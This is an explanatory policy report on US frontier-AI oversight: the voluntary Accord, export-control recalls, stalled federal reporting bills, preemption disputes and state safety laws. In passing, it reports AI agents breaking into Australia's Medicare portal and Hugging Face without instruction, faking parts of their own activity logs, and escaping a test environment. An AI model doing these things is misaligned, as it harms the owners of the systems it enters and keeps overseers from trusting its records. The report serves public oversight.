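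CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the Force and the six signatories set for the Accord at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. The companies committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. These dates make the Accord easier to check, since by January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But the companies are hiring their own auditors and have not promised to publish what the auditors find.

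### Which commitments the government can enforce

| Measure | What backs it | If a company doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 to 30 June) | The 2018 export statute, if it reaches this far | Civil or criminal penalties |
| Anthropic's promises to Commerce | Lutnick's letter of 30 June | Commerce could try to reimpose the licence requirement |
| Early access for the government under Order 14409 | The company's consent | The order names no penalty |
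| Controls and audits under the Accord | The executives' signatures | The Accord creates no legal duty |
| Prompt incident reports to the Force | The leaders' warning | No federal statute sets a penalty |

Only the first of these was a legal order to a company, and it is no longer in force. Nothing released by early October gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton later said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. They could use existing laws. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it might bring a case against a company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor. Hacking is a federal crime, but the main statute requires intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent breaks into a computer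 without being told to. Neither law makes it an offence to report a model's misbehaviour to the government late or not at all.

### Is this "de facto licensing"?

The Center for American Progress says the administration runs a de facto licensing system, in which it sets the standards and decides who gets early access to a model and when the public may have it. Transformer reached a similar conclusion the weekend after the Fable 5 order. The strongest evidence is the release of GPT-5.6, which went much as it would have under a formal licensing system. OpenAI had the model ready and wanted to release it to everyone, but waited because officials asked, and released it widely after they agreed.

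The Center also calls the Fable 5 order a stark contradiction of the promise in Order 14409. It was one as a matter of policy, but the two are legally compatible because the promise never limited the Commerce Department's powers under export law.

There are good reasons to doubt the label. Anthropic didn't need the government's approval to release Fable 5, and officials had to pull the model back afterwards. An export order alone wouldn't take a model away from Americans if the developer could verify its users' nationality. The Congressional Research Service says the executive order stops short of formal licensing, and Latham & Watkins found no mandatory obligations for developers in it. The public evidence of officials holding back a release comes from two companies within one month.

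The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 can fairly be called licensing, but what happened to Fable 5 was more like a recall. It is unclear whether "licensing" still fits. Anthropic has promised to coordinate with the government on its future models, but outsiders don't know whether the August framework lets officials object to a release or only look at the model first. Under a real licensing system, developers would at least have known what they had to prove, how long a decision would take and where to appeal.

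### Does informal control make a statute less necessary?

The government's ability to restrict models informally weakens one argument for a law, that the government would be helpless if a company released a dangerous model. In June, the Commerce Department got a model off the market within hours, far faster than Congress could have acted. Officials can also change a secret threshold as models improve, while a number in a statute may be out of date within a year. An administration that opposes regulation can therefore argue that it already has what it needs.

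But the power may not survive a court challenge, and a later president could decline to use it. The June events also gave companies a reason to want clearer rules. While complying with the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that by the end of the month some in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation. Several pending bills would give the government statutory powers over releases.

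The Atlantic Council outlined possible limits on a government power to suspend widely used models. Before a suspension, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The time limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted 19 days. Requiring a finding of harm might have prevented it, since the public evidence showed a possible misuse and no actual harm.

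The government needs a statute more for reporting than for emergency restrictions. It can use export controls to keep a model away from users, but officials don't learn from a licence requirement what a company's tests have found or what its agents did last week. The voluntary framework, as the order describes it, covers models being prepared for release. On 18 June, while Fable 5 was offline on national security grounds, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. No release review would have covered that agent, because it was internal.

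Informal control may discourage companies from volunteering information. The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing their findings with the government if their disclosures can lead to a shutdown. A company that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has to weigh the government's help against the risk of a letter like the one Anthropic received. A legal duty to report would remove that choice, and Congress could specify in the same law what officials may do with the reports.

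## Why have AI reporting bills stalled in Congress?

Members of Congress have written several bills that would require AI developers to report to the government or submit their models for testing. By October 2026, neither chamber had held a floor vote on any of the main ones. The strictest Senate bill had been pending for a year, and the most detailed House bill was eight weeks old when members went home to campaign. Press reports and public records show that House leaders chose other business, that AI legislation had to pass through many committees, and that senators failed to agree on a package. There is much less evidence that the Senate's 60-vote rule, a lack of technical staff or free-speech objections stopped these bills.

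### From licences to compulsory tests

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed that an independent body license companies that built advanced general-purpose models. To get a licence, a company would have had to test its models before release and have a programme for reporting incidents. The proposal was a short outline without legislative text, so no committee could vote on it.

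The two senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to start testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden's order used. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released such a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

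This is less than a licence, because the department would send the developer a report on the risks it found, and the developer could then release the model regardless of the findings. But the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing. It would have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", in case AI that surpasses human abilities seemed likely to arise.

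The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. In June 2026, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), still listed that referral as the latest action. John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, had introduced an earlier AI bill, S. 3312. The committee sent that bill to the full Senate, but the previous Congress ended in January 2025 without a vote on it.

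### The House bills of summer 2026

House members released two AI reporting proposals in June 2026. The first was part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents.

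Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate reporting bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). PolicyRisk's tracker page, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, lists the bill only as introduced.

Of these bills, Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) deals most purely with reporting. The Commerce Department would decide which models pose significant risks, and their developers would have seven days to report any of a list of events. The list includes a model trying to evade human oversight or get into systems without permission, the theft of model weights, and the discovery that a model could speed up work on weapons. It also includes near misses, in which serious harm was likely and only luck or an outsider prevented it.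 Violations would carry a penalty of up to $2 million per day.

If Commerce had designated the model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in by 19 August, seven days after documenting it, even if it did not yet have all the facts.

Moran's bill also addresses the worry that companies will keep quiet if their reports can be used against them. Officials could not use a report to regulate or penalise the developer, except for breaking the reporting law. They could still use it to prevent a risk to national security, so a company that reported a jailbreak could still receive an export-control letter like Anthropic's.

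Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

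The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three levels of duty, each adding to the one before. Its financial thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Who is included | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
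| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor every year; register with Commerce; send Commerce a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a verifier, licensed by Commerce, to judge whether its protections are adequate and report at least every six months |

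The 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The June draft had allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also notes that three of the four kinds of critical incident don't require any harm. One is "loss of control" of a model, which isn't in the bill's list of definitions. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it still had control of an agent carrying out a research task in Australia, however badly the agent behaved. It would have found Moran's wording about unauthorised access harder to avoid.

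Neither Moran's bill nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create access tiers. FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but this emergency power wouldn't create tiers either.

FRONTIER went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that referral.

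### What had cleared committee by September

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), published by Broadband Breakfast on 17 September, reported that the House Science Committee had approved 11 bills in July that carried most of the Great American AI Act, but that none had reached the House floor. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* instead lists ten bills, and *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026) dates the votes to 25 June rather than July, the same day Moran introduced his bill.

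Either count makes reporting rules look closer to passage than they were. The committee's list of ten bills includes neither FRONTIER nor Moran's bill. Some of the listed bills deal with federal data, AI education and the energy use of data infrastructure. Crowell & Moring describe the reporting in the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act as voluntary, despite the bill's name. The committee amended that bill by voice vote, which suggests that it was not very controversial.

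Obernolte told the same September conference that he hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and a floor vote in December on a bill recombining the pieces. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that, by 1 December, Trahan was reworking FRONTIER and might go ahead without Obernolte. It is unconfirmed whether any of the ten Science Committee bills has had a floor vote since September.

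### Causes that the record documents

In the House, the Speaker and the majority leader largely decide which bills get a vote. Members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a petition, but this is slow and normally requires some members of the majority to defy their leaders. On 16 September, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards, but the House left for recess that day.

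Summers and McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, gave two reasons on NPR for the early departure, neither of them related to AI. Republicans feared losing their majority and wanted to campaign, and they preferred to avoid certain votes, including one on impeaching Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The leaders still had some time for AI that week, as the House was preparing to vote on protecting residents from the costs of data centres, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*.

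Leaders' control of the floor is a good explanation for the lack of a vote on the bills that had cleared committee. It explains less about FRONTIER, which had not had a hearing. To pass it in September, the House would have had to skip the committee stage for a long, technical bill that was 55 days old. Newness doesn't explain why the Hawley-Blumenthal bill stalled, because the Senate Commerce Committee had had it since the previous autumn.

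Some of the delay came from a choice to wait for the president. The law firm Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes congressional Republicans as deferring to the White House on AI at the start of Trump's second term. In March 2026, after the administration released its own framework for AI legislation, Johnson, the majority leader and three committee chairs promised to act on it (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). They were therefore open to some federal AI legislation, but their promise was to carry out the administration's plan, and they made it months before FRONTIER existed.

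Committee boundaries also caused delay. When a House bill covers several subjects, the Speaker can refer it to several committees, each of which can hold it up unless the Speaker sets a deadline. The Great American AI Act covered research, cybersecurity, schools, teacher training, the workforce and model safety, and would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to Saxena. Its drafters split it up to avoid this, but Obernolte still called the process "frustratingly slow".

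Splitting the draft helped the easier parts, since the Science Committee could approve research bills without waiting for anyone else. It also left the most disputed part on its own in Energy and Commerce. That committee was not obviously hostile, since four of FRONTIER's six original sponsors are members (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). On 1 September, one of its subcommittees took up a narrower AI bill to study risks to telephone and data networks (APCO International, *House Subcommittee Advances Bill to Study Impacts of AI*, 2026). But members had introduced that bill in January, so it had been pending for much longer.

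A single committee for AI would remove some of these handovers. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported after the November election that some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. This is direct evidence of rivalry between committees, but it concerns the next Congress and came too late to affect the 2026 bills.

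The third documented cause is disagreement among members of Congress. Cruz postponed his committee's session on AI bills on 29 July because senators had not reached a bipartisan agreement, and Buchanan adds that Thune was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a separate bill about catastrophic risks. It isn't clear how much of the disagreement concerned reporting. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a House Democratic commission on AI opposed that bill within hours of its release. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Much of the criticism was about overriding state laws, not the duty to report.

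### Causes inferred from how Congress usually works

No reporting bill got far enough to face the Senate's 60-vote rule, the obstacle people mention most often, but the rule may have had an indirect effect. A committee can approve a bill by a simple majority, so Cruz didn't strictly need Democrats in July. He may have wanted their support because a party-line bill would have failed on the floor. That is a reasonable guess about his motives, but the only public reason given for the delay is the lack of an agreement.

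The Senate has also shown that it can act on AI. In June 2024, supporters of the DEFIANCE Act, a bill on non-consensual AI pornography, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Cynthia Lummis blocked it (Axios, *Catch me up*, 2024). The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced such images on a mass scale (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 9 November, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits that includes protections against data-centre energy costs. A bill can therefore get sixty votes when the harm is easy to see and affects both parties' voters. A duty to file confidential reports with the Commerce Department may not have the same appeal.

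A shortage of technical staff may also have contributed. Congress closed its own technology research office in 1995, and few members have Obernolte's training. But Summers and McDaniel reasonably argue that legislators don't need expert knowledge of a technology to regulate it, as long as they can set the goals and know which experts to trust. Moran's bill takes this approach by leaving the technical definitions to Commerce, and FRONTIER leaves much of the detail to regulations that Commerce would have to write within 180 days. Staffing could become a bigger problem at Commerce, since the spending package before Congress in January 2026 allowed at most $10 million for CAISI.

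Sponsors have clearly disagreed about which models to cover and how to update the list.

| Bill | Models covered | How the line could change |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal (2025) | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The Energy Department could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a law approving it |
| Moran (2026) | Those that Commerce judges a significant risk, mainly by capability | Commerce could change it by regulation |
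| FRONTIER (2026) | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties according to revenue and spending | Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them |

A July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, uses yet another test, defining a frontier model by its performance on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026).

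These differences matter. Training methods improve, so a future model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could be dangerous, and under FRONTIER, Commerce could not lower the threshold to include it. Moran's approach avoids that problem but gives Commerce wide discretion, and developers wouldn't know whether the law applied to them until the department had decided. Still, competing definitions are normal at this stage, and negotiators can agree on a number. There is no good evidence that the threshold held up any of these bills.

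Concern about compelled speech is the weakest explanation for the delay. The First Amendment limits when the government can make companies speak, though courts accept required factual disclosures more readily than forced opinions. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could make a similar argument against publishing its views on catastrophic risk, as FRONTIER would require. The argument is much weaker against a confidential notice that someone has stolen a model's weights. The objection could matter in court after a bill passes, but nothing in the record of these bills connects it to their delay.

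### What the missing privacy law can show

The United States has no general federal privacy law, although members of both parties have supported one for years. In July 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a privacy bill 53 to 2. Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker, never brought it to the floor, after officials in her home state of California objected that it would weaken their own law. In June 2024, the same committee, now under Republican control, cancelled a vote on a successor bill on the day the vote was scheduled. In late March, the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, was still waiting for the results of the committee's latest privacy working group.

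The comparison with the privacy bills shows that overwhelming support in committee doesn't guarantee a floor vote, whichever party is in charge. FRONTIER is in the same committee and faces a similar dispute over state law. The privacy bills failed before the AI industry was spending heavily on elections, so this kind of bill can fail without that spending.

Congress's failure to pass a privacy law can't show that lobbying is unimportant, because technology companies lobbied on privacy too. FRONTIER should also have fewer opponents to satisfy, since it would cover only a handful of developers, while a privacy law covers most businesses that hold customers' data. And supporters of a privacy law have been trying for more than two decades, whereas FRONTIER had been before the House for less than two months when members left in September, too short a time to count as the same kind of failure.

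Congress did pass a reporting law for cybersecurity in March 2022. It required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, once the responsible agency had written the detailed rules. Its supporters faced the same Senate rule, the same crowded calendar and industries that disliked the paperwork, but they attached it to a government spending bill. They could also point to a ransomware attack the previous May that had shut down a major fuel pipeline and caused shortages along the East Coast. The sponsors of the AI bills had no comparable emergency to cite until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by then the House had only a few working weeks left before the election.

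## Why does the dispute over state laws hold up a federal law?

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The White House and the sponsors of the leading House bill have both tried to preempt state AI laws. Technology companies want one national rule instead of many state ones, while supporters of the state laws won't give them up for a weaker federal law, and either side can stop a bill. No reporting bill has come to a vote, so the number of votes lost over preemption is unknown. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, spent months looking for a Democrat who would sign on to a bill that preempted state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

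### What three states require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed that December, and the state then negotiated amendments to align it with California's law, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three laws use the same core template.

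The California details in the table come from the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), except the penalty, which comes from the law firm O'Melveny. The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, except the starting date, which comes from IRMI, an insurance publisher. The Illinois deadlines, penalties and dates come from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

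| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | The same computing threshold; other thresholds closely follow California's |
| What they publish | A safety plan and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted report of a yearly outside audit |
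| What they send the state | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement of owners and contacts | Critical safety incidents; a disclosure statement; the audit results |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from reasonably believing one occurred; the same 24 hours | 72 hours from learning of one; the same 24 hours |
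| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

California and New York also require smaller companies that train a model above the threshold to report incidents, but the penalties in both laws apply only to large companies.

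New York's shorter deadline is a limited advance because the state defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, including the injury threshold. Both laws also count catastrophes, but only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, or damage exceeds $1 billion.

None of the three laws requires access tiering. California and New York make developers publish any general restrictions they place on a model's use, but do not require any restrictions. New York also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not whether the model is safe. Law firms' summaries of the Illinois act list no tiering duty either. Its main addition is the audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the first such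 annual requirement in the country.

### Attempts to override the states

The first attempt to block state AI laws offered their supporters nothing in return, since it included no federal safety rules. In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a tax and spending bill, using a budget procedure that let it pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with Senator Ted Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed. Still, Republicans held 53 seats, so Democrats could not have defeated the moratorium alone.

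Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force that would work only on challenges to the states' AI laws. It also barred states from some federal broadband money if their AI rules were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued in an op-ed four days later.

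The administration had more success with states that had not finished legislating. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill did not pass, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May with one that EPIC considered much weaker, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The Colorado law dealt mainly with automated decisions about people, such as hiring, and not with frontier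 models.

California and New York kept their laws, and Illinois passed a stricter one seven months after the order. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that existing federal regulation already preempts some conflicting state AI laws. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority. In late November, it was unclear whether the task force or the commission's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress acted.

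On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. Legislation was a better legal route than an executive order, because Congress can clearly preempt state laws on AI development. But a bill needed votes from Democrats, and supporters of the state laws feared a "minimally burdensome" federal rule. EPIC called the framework "light on protection" the day it was published.

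Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years in exchange for federal reporting and audits, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the draft, according to LawAI. The FRONTIER Act that followed has a narrower preemption clause, which would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set conditions for their own purchases.

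### Why neither side accepts the trade

Twelve days after the June draft was released, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing its three-year freeze. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". They worried that judges might read "development" broadly enough to strike down laws that the sponsors had meant to leave alone. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some in the industry also opposed the draft, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect it to get out of committee.

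Supporters of state laws worry partly about what a federal standard would contain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that even SB 53 would be too weak. It said the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". According to the California Legislature, late amendments had cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. If Congress copied SB 53 and preempted stricter state laws, Illinois would lose its audit requirement.

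They would also lose a second enforcer. At present, a state attorney general can sue a developer even if the federal administration opposes the law. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule with an announcement, and a future administration could do the same with a federal reporting law. If that law had preempted the state ones, nobody would enforce the reporting duty. This risk is the best reason to be wary of the trade. Congress could remove it by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law, but not by making the federal rules stricter on paper.

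Companies argue that, without preemption, a federal law would add a fourth set of duties to the existing three. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said at a panel in December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that a harmonised national approach was what mattered (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, Butler wanted Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them. In principle, a strong national rule would satisfy both sides, but they disagree about what happens if Congress passes a weak one.

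Developers have been less united than their trade groups. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that in 2025 OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed SB 53 and asked for national policy instead, while Anthropic said it preferred federal rules but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that by July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the Illinois act, which includes audits.

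A time limit on preemption was meant as a compromise, but it gives each side a reason not to agree. Companies would have to deal with state regulation again after three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the December panel, arguing that states couldn't respond to new risks during that time.

Each side can also block the other, by controlling the House floor or using the Senate's 60-vote rule. In January, Democrats take over the House and will have 56 seats in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will control the agenda, but to pass a bill they will still need four Republican senators and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trahan has already outlined a rewrite of FRONTIER that would leave stronger state laws in force.

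Both sides can accept another year without a federal law, and each prefers that to a bad one. Supporters of the state laws keep those laws, and the large developers face duties they can already meet.

### How much of a patchwork is there?

The industry argues that Congress should preempt state AI laws because the patchwork is too confusing and costly to follow. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that allowing "confusing and costly parochial AI policies" would hurt the country's own chances at the start of a race with China. He counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills, including over 130 in New York, and argued that lawmakers in Sacramento and Albany should not dictate policy for the nation.

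Most of those bills have nothing to do with reporting on frontier models. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and only two of the frontier laws date from that year. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 also covers state AI laws in general, so it can't show what a duty to report incidents costs a handful of developers. About $561 billion of the estimate is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist expects because he assumes that companies would adopt AI faster.

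The state frontier laws mostly overlap, and a developer can meet the main duties of each without breaking another. California and New York use nearly identical wording for the models covered, the incidents that must be reported and the facts a report must contain. Their deadlines differ, but a company that reports within 72 hours also meets a 15-day limit. Illinois requires an audit, which adds work, but neither of the other laws forbids one.

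Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, goes further and calls the three laws a "coherent compliance regime" that appears to be intentionally coordinated. Companies have begun to treat the laws as one regime. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions a voluntary governance framework designed for all three. Some free-market groups also have few objections to them. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation approves of SB 53 for requiring disclosure rather than technical mandates or approval before release, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

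The duplication is still a nuisance. A developer with one serious incident in 2027 would have to notify an emergency office in California, a financial regulator in New York, and both an emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. But the states have already partly fixed this. California and New York let their offices accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is substantially equivalent or stricter, though New York would still ask for copies of the reports. Illinois also accepts compliance with "equivalent" federal standards, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*.

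Congress could therefore reduce much of the duplication in incident reporting without preempting state law. On deadlines alone, FRONTIER's 72 hours would match New York's, while the seven days in Nathaniel Moran's bill would be strict enough for California but not for New York. Companies might reasonably object that the state offices "may" accept a federal rule but don't have to. In California and New York, the clause also covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to produce the safety plan and other documents each state requires.

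The patchwork argument is stronger as a forecast than as a description of current law. Schruers told the panel about a real conflict between online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do it. Frontier AI laws could come to conflict in the same way. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, one of which will require auditors to register with the state from 2029. Days later he ordered officials to consider placing auditors inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. If another state required a different kind of switch, a developer could face two incompatible requirements. California and Illinois evidently see a danger in having too many sets of rules,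 because each state's frontier law stops its cities and counties from regulating frontier AI.

Some opponents argue that the Constitution already limits such laws. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, say that bills like California's and New York's risk imposing costs on other states that far outweigh their local benefits. They add that Congress's inaction doesn't entitle states to fill the gap. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs for pork sold in California. That law made farmers rebuild their barns, so a law requiring AI developers to send a few documents would be harder to strike down.

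### SB 53's first year

SB 53 had its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and the law did not apply. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators, whom the company let in on its own terms. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation.

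The closest category in the statute was for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The category excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but this was a test of hacking, so the exclusion may not have applied. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which left the office some discretion. Its spokesperson said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

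Even the law's supporters can't tell how well companies follow the rest of it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first anonymised figures on incidents are due from 1 January 2027, but a low number would be hard to interpret because the law's definition of an incident leaves out so much.

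*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the fullest assessment of SB 53 so far. It describes the law as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and officials check the claims. The study calls the law a critical first step, but concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. The Hugging Face case supports both recommendations. One contributor has since taken a job at the state office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the study now works at OpenAI. These jobs give them a stake in the law, which is a reason for some caution about the study's favourable view of the overall approach, though its criticisms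 agree with what officials said in August.

### Do state laws relieve the pressure for a federal one?

State laws could make a federal law seem less urgent, because a member of Congress could conclude that the states are already handling the problem. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, so people in Texas would benefit from safety plans that Illinois requires. California may also pass incident reports on to the federal government.

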